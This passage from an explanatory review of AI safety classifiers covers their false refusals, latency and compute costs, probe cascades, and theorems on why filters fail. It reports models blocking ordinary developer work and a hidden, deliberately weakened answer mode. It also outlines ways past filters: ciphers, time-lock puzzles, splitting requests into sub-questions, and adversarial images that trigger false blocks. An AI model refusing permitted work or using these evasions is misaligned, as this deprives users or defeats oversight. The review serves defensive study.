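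This was one question, graded by the person who wrote it. A model can also answer more legitimate questions because it refuses almost nothing. *RefusalBench* (2026), which compares 19 models on biological research prompts, includes 15 control prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused at most 1.3% of the time. These models are older than the ones Constantinides and Quick tested, but their results show why a low refusal rate alone isn't evidence of good judgement.

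The hacking classifiers have blocked ordinary requests from software developers. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, blocking a question about new configuration options for git, a standard tool for tracking code changes.

In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the developer Herman Õunapuu describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the session. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the problem and helped fix it. He argues that the block hindered only the defender, because criminals can use unrestricted models.

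His argument is strongest for tasks that open models can do as well as leading ones, and weaker for the hardest tasks, where a leading model might give an attacker help that no open model could.

According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. When prompts are passed on, the benchmark score partly measures Opus 4.8, the weaker model. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts and replies for 30 days.

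### Fallback and verified access

When a classifier wrongly flags a request, falling back to a weaker model does less harm than refusing outright, because the user still gets an answer. A developer can therefore justify a lower threshold. The benefit depends on the task. A weaker model can probably explain a blood test just as well, but it may be of little use to someone who chose the stronger model for a difficult research problem.

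Fallback also works better when users know about it. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 showed a notice when it switched models for biology or security requests, but launched with a hidden limit on help with AI development. The model still answered those requests, but Anthropic deliberately made its help less effective. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics argued that a tool should either do what the user asks or openly refuse. A hidden limit also keeps users from reporting false positives, since they can't tell a restricted answer from a poor one.

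Verified access instead gives the developer information that the text doesn't contain. A penetration tester and a criminal may send identical requests, and Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authority. Checking users' identities should lower $\pi$ in the base-rate formula, the share of requests that are attacks. A block is then even more likely to be a mistake, which justifies a higher threshold for verified users.

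Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models since October 2026.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Two weeks, but currently longer |
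| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations seeking Red Team Access need background checks and company-controlled devices, among other measures, presumably because a stolen account would give a criminal the same permissions. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, and a security firm needs separate approval to serve clients. The programme isn't available on the free plan.

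Õunapuu objects to the wait, the identity check and the loss of data privacy, and to needing approval to protect his own service. Anthropic does require most members to let it retain their data, although organisations already exempt for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic says in its guidance that developers don't need the programme to review code or patch known problems. By that standard, the block on Õunapuu's one-line fix was an error, and asking him to verify his identity would be a poor remedy. He also wanted to test whether published attack code would work against his service, which is the kind of task the programme is meant for.

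Anthropic warns verified users that the model and its classifiers may still refuse permitted work. The company has started a similar program for professional biologists, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives them access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

### Attacks that make a guard block harmless content

An attacker can also cause false refusals. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack on guards that screen images. The attacker makes small changes to harmless pictures and posts them online. When someone uses one of these pictures in an ordinary request, the guard mistakes it for forbidden content and blocks the request. A competitor could use this to make a service unreliable.

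The attacker in these tests had full access to the guard's weights and ran 2,000 optimisation steps on each image, but did not know what users would ask about it. The four targets were Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. Given realistic user requests with the images, the guards blocked 75.6% to 85.9% of the altered images from one collection of everyday photographs, but at most 0.4% of the originals. The attacker could also choose the violation category, and in one test Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled 80.6% of the harmless images as violent crime.

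Against a version of the attack with smaller changes, compressing the images lowered the success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing them lowered it to 61.4%.

The attack's main limitation is that images made for one guard fooled the others less than 4% of the time. A product that runs an unmodified open guard is therefore much more exposed to this attack than one with a private guard. Shi and colleagues point out that a hostile competitor might even prefer this limitation, because the images would disrupt the target's service but not the competitor's own.

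## What does screening cost in computation and delay?

Screening uses computing power, delays the first word of a reply, and can delay later words while the system holds them back for checking. Computing use and delay can change independently. For example, if a provider runs the input classifier and the main model at the same time, the user may notice no delay. But both still use computing power, including for replies the main model starts before the classifier blocks the request.

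The amount of computation screening requires depends mainly on the size of the guard model. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every message with a language model as capable as the main one could double the cost of the service. Guard models also take up memory on the processor. Wang and colleagues found that Prompt Guard needed almost none, while guards built on large language models needed much more.

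Wang and colleagues define extra delay as the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it. Most of the guardrails they ran on Nvidia H800 processors added no more than half a second to harmless requests. The same guard model added more delay when checking replies than when checking prompts, because it had to wait for the main model to finish. On attack prompts, some input guards reduced the average response time, since a blocked request needs no reply. Delay is therefore best measured on harmless requests, which make up nearly all real traffic.

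### Holding text back or withdrawing it

Chatbots usually stream their replies, showing each word as the model generates it. Sharma and colleagues treat streaming and a short wait for the first word as requirements for a practical safeguard. But many guards judge only complete replies. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predict, Don't React* that a developer using such a guard can either hold the whole reply until the check is finished or show text before the verdict and risk exposing something harmful. If the text is withdrawn afterwards, the user may already have read it, and a program that records the stream will still have a copy.

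Guards that check a reply as it grows make the choice less stark. Suppose the system shows each token at once while the guard works alongside the main model. If the guard needs $r$ milliseconds per decision and the model produces a token every $g$ milliseconds, Kavumba and colleagues estimate the number of extra tokens that reach the user before a block takes effect as

$$
L_{\text{extra}} = \max\left(0, \left\lceil \frac{r}{g} \right\rceil - 1\right).
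$$

If a guard takes 25 ms per decision and the model produces a token every 10 ms, two extra tokens would get through before the guard decides. The guards that Kavumba and colleagues built took 2.4 to 9.5 ms per decision, while Llama 3 8B took 9.8 ms per token and Llama 3 70B took 99.2 ms, so on average no extra tokens would get through. The largest guard was only slightly faster than Llama 3 8B, however, and an occasional slow decision could still expose a token. The team's accuracy tests also required two "unsafe" verdicts in a row, which adds a token that this calculation leaves out.

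The alternative is to hold back a small amount of text at a time. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three schedules by replaying recorded replies. The average reply had 160 tokens in 16 chunks of roughly a sentence each, and each check took 36 ms.

| Schedule | Added time by the end of the reply | What the user sees before a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One check after the reply is complete | 36 ms | The whole reply, unless the system holds it back |
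| Generation pauses for a check after each chunk | 576 ms | Nothing unchecked |
| The guard checks one chunk while the model writes the next | 36 ms at up to 160 tokens per second, 102.5 ms at 320 | Nothing unchecked |

The third schedule works at speeds up to 160 tokens per second because each ten-token chunk takes at least 62.5 ms to generate, so the guard finishes checking one chunk before the next is ready. At 320 tokens per second, the guard falls slightly behind.

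These figures don't include the delay before the first text appears. At 20 tokens per second, the model takes half a second to write the first chunk, and the guard takes another 36 ms to check it. The user waits about 0.54 seconds for the first text, compared with 0.05 seconds for the first token of an unscreened reply. Checking in parallel doesn't reduce computation, because the guard still runs 16 times.

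Frequent checks also give a guard more chances to raise a false alarm. On Yu and colleagues' own test set, a version of Qwen3Guard built for complete replies flagged 45% of harmless replies at some point as they grew, while the version built for streaming flagged 13%. But stopping a harmful reply early saves the main model from generating between 64 and 451 tokens per reply on average across five test sets.

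### How long one check takes

Published timings range from a few milliseconds to more than a second. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) compares guards that each read one prompt at a time on an Nvidia H100 processor. Its times for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma come from earlier work that also used an H100. *Safety Sentry* (2026) reports times on an A40, an older and slower processor, for guards that check each step an AI agent takes. Kavumba and colleagues used H100s and timed each new decision on a reply already 1,024 tokens long.

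| Guard model | Parameters | Processor | Text checked | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 22 million | H100 | One prompt | 9.2 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 86 million | H100 | One prompt | 9.5 ms |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | H100 | One prompt | 58 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | H100 | One prompt | 59 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | A40 | One agent step | 150 ms |
| Safety Sentry | 4 billion | A40 | One agent step | 1,570 ms |
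| StreamGuard (Kavumba and colleagues) | 1 billion | H100 | Next token of a reply | 3.2 ms |
| StreamGuard (Kavumba and colleagues) | 8 billion | H100 | Next token of a reply | 9.5 ms |

Model size explains only part of the variation in delay. The two versions of Prompt Guard 2 take almost the same time, so choosing the smaller one mainly saves memory. In *RealGuard* (2026), plain classification took 29 ms with a one-billion-parameter guard and 68 ms with an eight-billion-parameter guard, a little more than twice as long.

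The amount of text a guard generates affects delay more than its size does. Safety Sentry is half the size of the larger Llama Guard 3 but takes ten times as long, because it generates about 78 tokens explaining its decision and Llama Guard generates about three. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) found the same ratio on a single H100. Its guard, ARBITER, generates arguments for and against each prompt before deciding, and took 0.664 seconds on average, compared with 0.067 seconds for a guard without reasoning. StreamGuard is fast because it generates no text. It scores each new token and reuses its stored computation on the earlier text.

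Timings from different studies are hard to compare because processors, prompts and batch sizes differ. For example, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* describes a guard that replaces ARBITER's written reasoning with internal representations. When only a verdict was needed, it was 133 times as fast as ARBITER on single prompts but 23 times as fast on batches of 50. Busy providers can screen more prompts on each processor by batching them, so a guard's delay on a single prompt is a poor guide to the processor time it needs at scale.

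### When an agent needs many checks

Delays that a chatbot user would barely notice add up when a guard checks every step an AI agent takes, such as calling a tool, reading a file or running a command. If each check takes $t$ seconds and the task needs $n$ of them, the guard adds $nt$ seconds unless the checks overlap with other work. In *StepGuard* (2026), each check took 0.6 seconds and tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark needed 4.22 checks on average. The guard added 2.5 seconds per task, about 7% of the total task time.

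The number of checks can affect total delay more than the speed of each check. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a guard for coding agents that asks a language model to judge critical system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. On ordinary programming tasks without an attack, it made an average of 7.8 such decisions per task, which raised the cost by 38% and the time from 60 to 108 seconds. A competing system, AgentSentinel, made 63.7 model calls per task and raised the cost by 364% and the time by 356%. Dividing the added time by the number of checks gives about six seconds per check for AgentBouncer and a little over three for AgentSentinel.

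A single Llama Guard check on the user's prompt added almost no overhead in the same tests, but a check that runs only at the start can't catch an injection in a file the agent opens later. AgentBouncer's developers suggest reducing overhead by putting more resources into fixed lists of allowed and forbidden items, which can be checked without a model.

A guard that sends the agent back to revise its plan adds even more delay. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), this feedback raised the average time per step from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, including the time the agent spent replanning. The largest added delay for one step was 24 seconds.

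### The arithmetic of a cascade

If a cascade's cheap first stage costs $c_1$ per message, its second stage costs $c_2$, and the first escalates a share $e$ of messages to the second, the average cost is

$$
C = c_1 + e\,c_2.
$$

In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested at Anthropic, the first classifier used about a third as much computation as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If $c_2 = 1$, the total computation is $0.333 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.433$. The first stage accounts for $0.333 / 0.433$, or about 77%, of that total, even though it uses less computation per input.

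Escalating fewer messages would therefore save little computation. Halving the escalated share to 5% would lower the total only from 0.433 to 0.383, and a cascade that escalated nothing would still use a third as much computation as running the second stage on every message. Most further savings have to come from a first stage that uses less computation.

The formula gives an average, but most users wait only for the fast check, while those whose messages look suspicious wait for both. The share of messages escalated can also rise suddenly if many people start asking about a sensitive topic, so the provider needs spare capacity for the second stage.

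### How a probe scores a conversation

A probe is a much cheaper first stage because the main model has already done most of the work. As a language model reads or writes each token, it computes a long list of numbers at every layer, called activations. Anthropic's probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. Let $\psi_t$ be the activations from all layers at token $t$. The probe's raw score is

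$$
z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b,
$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. A function $\sigma$ then turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1.

Scores for single tokens are noisy, and one false spike would be enough to flag a conversation. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over a window of 16 tokens:

$$
\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.
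$$

If one token scores 12 and the other 15 score −4, the average is −3, which still indicates a harmless passage. If all 16 score 2, the average is 2 and the passage looks suspicious. In operation, the system uses a running average that mixes each new score with the previous average, so it stores only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

The training also has to avoid the problem that affected the older output classifier, whose whole-reply labels pushed up the scores of harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues do this by giving each position its own weight in the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

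$$
\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\bigl(h, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\bigr), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}}}.
$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. The full formula also includes an adjustable temperature, which the team set to 1. Positions with high scores get nearly all the weight.

Suppose the first half of a harmful exchange scores −4 at every position and the second half scores 4. The penalty at each position is about 4.02 in the first half and 0.02 in the second. With equal weights, training would mainly raise the scores of the harmless opening. With the new weights, the opening gets 0.03% of the total weight, so the probe can score it as harmless with almost no penalty.

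The same rule penalizes false alarms heavily. If a harmless exchange scores −4 at 99 positions and 4 at one, the high score gets about 97% of the weight and a penalty of 4.02. Probes trained with both smoothing and weighting missed fewer recorded attacks than probes trained with only one.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving with Google's open Gemma 3 models. They assume that the 27-billion-parameter model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe that reads them all needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or $2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$ operations per token. A separate classifier the size of the four-billion-parameter Gemma needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

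Operation counts can understate the delay, however. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a more elaborate guard that also reads the main model's internal activity. The guard added about 2.3 ms per generated token to Qwen3-8B, or roughly 2.4 seconds over a 1,024-token reply. This includes the time spent extracting activations and passing verdicts between processors. A simple linear probe should add less delay, but its speed also depends on how quickly data can be moved.

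Probes are also less portable than text classifiers. Using one requires access to the main model's activations, and a probe trained on one model's activations generally won't work on another's.

### From 23.7% to less than 1%

Sharma and colleagues estimated in January 2025 that their input and output classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They applied estimated costs per token to a random sample of Claude.ai traffic and assumed efficient software, so the figure is a projection. They estimated that prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier would add more.

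A year later, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by the computing power their safeguards used, setting the older pair of classifiers at 100.

| System | Computing cost of safeguards | Traffic that reaches the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output pair | 100 | No second stage |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | No second stage |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | about 10% |
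| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 3.5 | about 5.5% |

The cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Most of that reduction came from a newer second-stage model with more efficient software, which cut computation threefold by itself. Cascading accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

The probe made a bigger difference. The cascade's second stage handles 10% of traffic and uses 23% of the cascade's compute, so running it on all traffic would take about 64 on the table's scale. The probe system escalates 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and 5.5% of 64 is 3.5. Nearly all of the probe system's compute therefore goes to the classifier rather than the probe.

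The 3.5% is relative to the compute used by the older safeguards, not the compute used to run Claude. If the older pair added about 23.7% to the main model's compute, the new system adds about 0.8%. This conversion is rough because Sharma and colleagues calculated the 23.7% for a different pair of classifiers guarding an earlier Claude model.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report similar savings. They estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language model classifier. Their cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash could achieve a lower error rate than Flash alone with about a fiftieth of the computation. Since the probe uses so little, that figure implies that the cascade sent only about 2% of inputs to Flash, well below the 8% at which it made the fewest errors.

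### What a cheap first stage can miss

A cascade that blocks only in its second stage stops a share $ab$ of attacks, where $a$ is the share that the first stage escalates and $b$ is the share of those that the second stage blocks. With $a = 0.9$, even a perfect second stage leaves one attack in ten unblocked. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold of its cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its internal red-teaming. Those attacks were already known, however, and a new attack that gets a low score from the first classifier never reaches the better one.

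The probe and the text classifier make different mistakes, so averaging their scores helps. But it doesn't solve this problem, because Anthropic's system averages them only after the probe has escalated the exchange. On recorded attacks, a version of this cascade did better than the text classifier alone with a hundredth of the computation, which implies that the probe escalated about 1% of exchanges. In production it escalated 5.5%, which may provide some margin for unfamiliar attacks. The bounty results include only one serious vulnerability, which is too little data to show whether that margin is enough.

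The probe's design matters a great deal, as Kramár and colleagues found with probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested some on very long ones, where the request came before, after or among large amounts of code. Harmless prompts in the long test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Long-prompt attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
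|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99% | 70% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| DeepMind's selected probe | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

The simplest probe fails because it averages over hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a short harmful request barely changes that average. Using the highest running average finds the request but gives a long harmless prompt many chances to score high by accident. DeepMind's selected probe learns which tokens to emphasise and averages over short windows. This avoids most of both problems and takes almost the same computation to run. Training another type of probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much computation.

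Anthropic cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens in its tests on recorded attacks, so those tests give little evidence of how its probe would handle prompts this long. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the text classifiers did. In a cascade, these false alarms mostly add computation, because the second stage can still let the questions through.

A skilled attacker would look for requests that the first stage misses. DeepMind's selected probe missed twice as many disguised requests as Flash did, and its cascade lets a message through without consulting Flash if the probe's score is low enough. A developer could check for such misses by sending a random 1% of the passed messages to the second stage, which would add only $0.01\,c_2$ to the average computation per message, but the sample would catch few of them because real attacks are rare. If 100 million messages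 included 100 attacks and the first stage missed ten, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including any of those ten. Developers therefore have to find most of these misses by attacking the first stage themselves.

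## Are there proofs that filters must fail?

Researchers have proved that certain kinds of filter can't be perfect. Each proof depends on assumptions about the model, the filter or the attacker, and none shows how much effort it takes to get past a particular product.

### Puzzles that a weaker filter can't solve

A filter usually has much less computing power than the model it protects. The best-known result, from *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), is that an attacker could exploit this gap by hiding a forbidden request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't.

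The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from the 1990s. The puzzle's maker picks two secret prime numbers $p$ and $q$, multiplies them to get $n$, and publishes $n$ with a starting number $r$. The solution is

$$
r^{(2^t)} \bmod n,
$$

the remainder after squaring $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in all, and dividing by $n$. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do all $t$ squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help. The maker can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent $2^t$ to its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

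For example, take $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, so that $n = 77$. A solver has to work through the remainders 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates $2^4 = 16$. Real puzzles use much larger primes and many more squarings.

A filter might block anything that looks like a puzzle, so the proof also hides the puzzle in the random word choices of an ordinary, harmless-looking prompt. The theorem then says that for any model $M$ and any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a modified model $M'$ and a source of adversarial prompts with three properties:

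- $M'$ answers the hidden request as $M$ would answer it if someone asked openly.
- On harmless prompts, $M'$ almost always behaves exactly like $M$.
- No efficient filter can reliably distinguish the adversarial prompts from the harmless ones.

*Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, defines "efficient" for this theorem. The theorem covers filters limited to far fewer than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, where $t$ is the number of steps the model can take per token and $\varepsilon$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5 and the model took a trillion steps per token, the theorem would cover only filters that use far fewer than a million. It doesn't cover a filter that takes a tenth as many steps as the model.

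Only steps that must run in sequence count towards this limit. In today's systems, the largest gap in sequential steps between the main model and its guard probably comes from written reasoning, since a main model may generate thousands of tokens before it answers, while many guards generate only a few.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The cryptographic assumption, that time-lock puzzles are secure, is the least controversial. Nobody has proved it, but cryptographers have studied these puzzles for decades. A quantum computer could break the version based on primes, but newer versions rest on a different problem that may resist quantum attacks.

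The assumption that filters are much weaker than models is also reasonable. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) point out in the published version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, that Llama Guard 4 is far smaller than leading models. They also argue that a filter as powerful as the model wouldn't solve the problem, because the developer would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe. This argument about cost and trust is plausible, but it isn't part of the theorem. Their conclusion that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability also goes beyond the theorem, which doesn't cover filters only somewhat weaker than the model.

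The most questionable assumption is that the model looks for a puzzle in every prompt, solves it and follows the instructions it finds. $M'$ does this because the proof constructs it that way. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that the theorem therefore doesn't show that a given deployed model can be jailbroken. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) extends the result to any filter-based system and any future technology, which is much broader than what the theorem proves.

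Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body imposing a filter without access to the model's internals needs one that works for every possible model, so a single counterexample is enough to show that the filter fails. They conclude that auditors should have access to model weights. The argument is a good one for a regulator who distrusts a developer, but it matters less to a company guarding a model it trained itself.

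They also argue that contrived weaknesses can become real. Their 2025 version cites a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, in which thieves stole more than $60 million by using a flaw that had looked like a theoretical edge case.

Real models sometimes decode disguised requests. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers inspired by the theorem used a simple cipher to get forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok in 2025. Quanta calls this a failure of filters, but Ball and colleagues say the same work beat the models' built-in safeguards, so it is weak evidence about separate classifiers. In a small static test by Ball and colleagues, encoding known jailbreaks raised the share that passed Llama Guard 2 from 34% to between 66% and 88%. A developer can train a guard to recognise a common cipher, but that approach wouldn't work against a true time-lock puzzle.

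The 2025 paper also proves stronger results, in which a filter fails even if it has more computing power than the model, as long as it runs in polynomial time. These results require even more cooperation from the model, which must share a secret key with the attacker or publish a key that attackers can use.

### Can a program judge what a text means?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can judge every text correctly, however much computing power it has. Their argument concerns texts that contain computer programs.

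No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it would ever delete a user's files. For any program $P$, one can write a second program that runs $P$ in isolation and deletes the files if $P$ finishes. A checker that could decide whether the second program deletes the files would therefore also determine whether $P$ finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that whether a program finishes is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every program. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

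Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out the limits of this argument in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. If a model can produce every finite text, a guard that makes no errors exists exactly when the policy is decidable. For an undecidable policy, a guard that catches every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. If replies have a maximum length, however, there are finitely many of them, so a perfect guard exists in principle as a gigantic lookup table, though the proof doesn't show how to build it.

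A guard's errors can be infinite in number yet extremely rare. Suppose a finite list of texts accounts for 99.9% of a model's ordinary replies. A guard that passes the permitted texts on the list and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden text through, and wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of replies. This shows that undecidability alone doesn't imply a high error rate, although the design is impractical because someone would have to judge every text on the list correctly.

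The argument also doesn't apply to every policy. A ban on particular phrases is decidable. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specific actions by an AI agent if it sees each action in advance and can stop it. The monitor only has to recognise a forbidden action when the agent attempts it, not predict what the agent will do.

### Replies in code

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument does hold for replies of limited length. Suppose a filter permits text $x$ and forbids text $y$. A user could ask the model to encode $y$ as $x$, then decode the reply. If the filter has to block every text that the user might decode into something forbidden, it has to block $x$ too. The same is true of every other permitted text, so such a filter must block everything or nothing.

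The strict result requires a model that can apply any code without mistakes and a filter that sees only the reply. Glukhov and colleagues say it doesn't hold if the filter also sees the prompt, as an exchange classifier does. Such a filter could notice the user setting up the code.

Cunningham and colleagues' tests on science questions showed that codes can also make answers much less useful. In Glukhov and colleagues' most extreme case, the filter allows only two replies, so each conversation reveals one bit of the hidden answer. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character answer would take 8,000 conversations, and the model would have to work from the same hidden answer every time.

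### Forbidden knowledge from permitted answers

An attacker may not need to encode anything if a harmful project can be split into harmless questions. Glukhov and colleagues use the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. Each of its functions may be ordinary code, so a user could request them in separate conversations and combine them. Classifying each reply more accurately wouldn't help, because each one is permissible by itself.

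This argument's weak point is that the attacker has to know which parts to request and how to combine them. For example, any forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but someone who knows which letters to request already has the text. Splitting a project therefore most helps an attacker who understands the outline but lacks the details.

A follow-up paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), tested how much knowledge leaks this way. It used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. A small attacker model asked a larger model related sub-questions and used the answers to choose an option. Llama Guard screened both sides of the conversation. The attacker could only send queries, and typically sent about six per question.

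The team measured leakage as

$$
p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0},
$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities that the attacker model gave the correct option before and after the conversation. With natural logarithms, going from 25% to 90% counts as a leakage of 1.15.

| Attacker model | Method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per question, biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
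| Mistral 7B | Sub-questions | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 and 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | Automated jailbreak | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 and 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sub-questions | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 and 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Automated jailbreak | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 and 0.58 |

Sub-questions leaked more information than the jailbreak in every comparison, although the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be chance. Answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than completing a weapons project, so the results don't show how much the method would help a real attacker.

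The paper also proves that preventing such leaks makes the system less useful. If each answer leaks at most $\epsilon$ and the answers don't depend on one another, $k$ answers leak at most $k\epsilon$. To keep the total within 0.5 over 50 questions, a developer could allow 0.01 per answer. One way to guarantee that limit is to withhold answers at random. If the worst possible question would leak 1, the system could answer only 1% of the time, and legitimate users would lose 99% of the benefit.

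Random withholding is a crude defence, so this example exaggerates how much usefulness is lost. Under the paper's more general bound, a system can remain useful to people whose questions have little to do with the forbidden subject, but it unavoidably becomes less useful to those who legitimately need nearly the same knowledge as the attacker.

### Filters that see the reply or the model's activations

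The main theorem of Ball and colleagues covers only filters that check prompts. In the proof's construction, the model answers the hidden request in plain language, so an output classifier could recognise the reply as harmful.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about filters that see both the prompt and the reply. It holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, but it assumes that judging whether a reply is harmful takes far more computation than the filter can do. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. The assumption fits this plan better than it fits readable instructions for making a poison. They accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

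The gap in computing power may not matter if the filter can read the main model's activations, as a probe does. The main model solves the puzzle and then processes the hidden request like any other, so the probe doesn't have to solve it. The probe could detect the request at that point, but it isn't guaranteed to.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows why access to a model's internals isn't always enough to detect a backdoor. It studies a game in which an attacker secretly changes a model so that it behaves differently on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and on almost no others. The defender sees the complete model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. With unlimited computing power, the defender can usually win if the attacker's change affects few enough inputs. An efficient defence also exists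 for decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, when inputs are uniformly random. For general circuits, no efficient defence exists under standard cryptographic assumptions, because the attacker can scramble the circuit so that the defender can't learn anything useful from its description.

This limits what probes can guarantee against someone who tampered with the model. It has much less bearing on ordinary jailbreaks, since a user who only writes prompts can't rearrange the model's internals to hide an attack.

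### Can anyone certify a guard?

For image classifiers, researchers can sometimes prove that no change below a certain size will alter the verdict. Changes to text have no equally natural measure of size, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) therefore certifies regions of a classifier's internal activity. These certificates don't translate into a number of words that an attacker could change without altering the verdict.

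Researchers trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded each classifier's final internal representation of 10,000 toxic texts, with each text represented as a point, then drew boxes around these points and calculated the lowest score anywhere in each box. If that score was above the threshold, the classifier would provably flag everything in the box. Every configuration they tried failed this test.

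A failure doesn't necessarily reveal a usable attack. Suppose a classifier's raw score is $2x_1 - x_2$, and two toxic texts lie at (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both score 2, or a probability of 0.88. The box around them also contains the point (1, 4), which scores −2, or 0.12. The box therefore has a hole, but there may be no text that produces that point. Kezins and colleagues can't convert the holes they found back into prompts.

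They also modelled the toxic texts as bell-shaped clusters and calculated the share of each cluster above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, certified coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. BERT reached 100% with a threshold low enough to catch every toxic example in the evaluation set. These figures describe typical toxic text, but an attacker would look for the exceptions.

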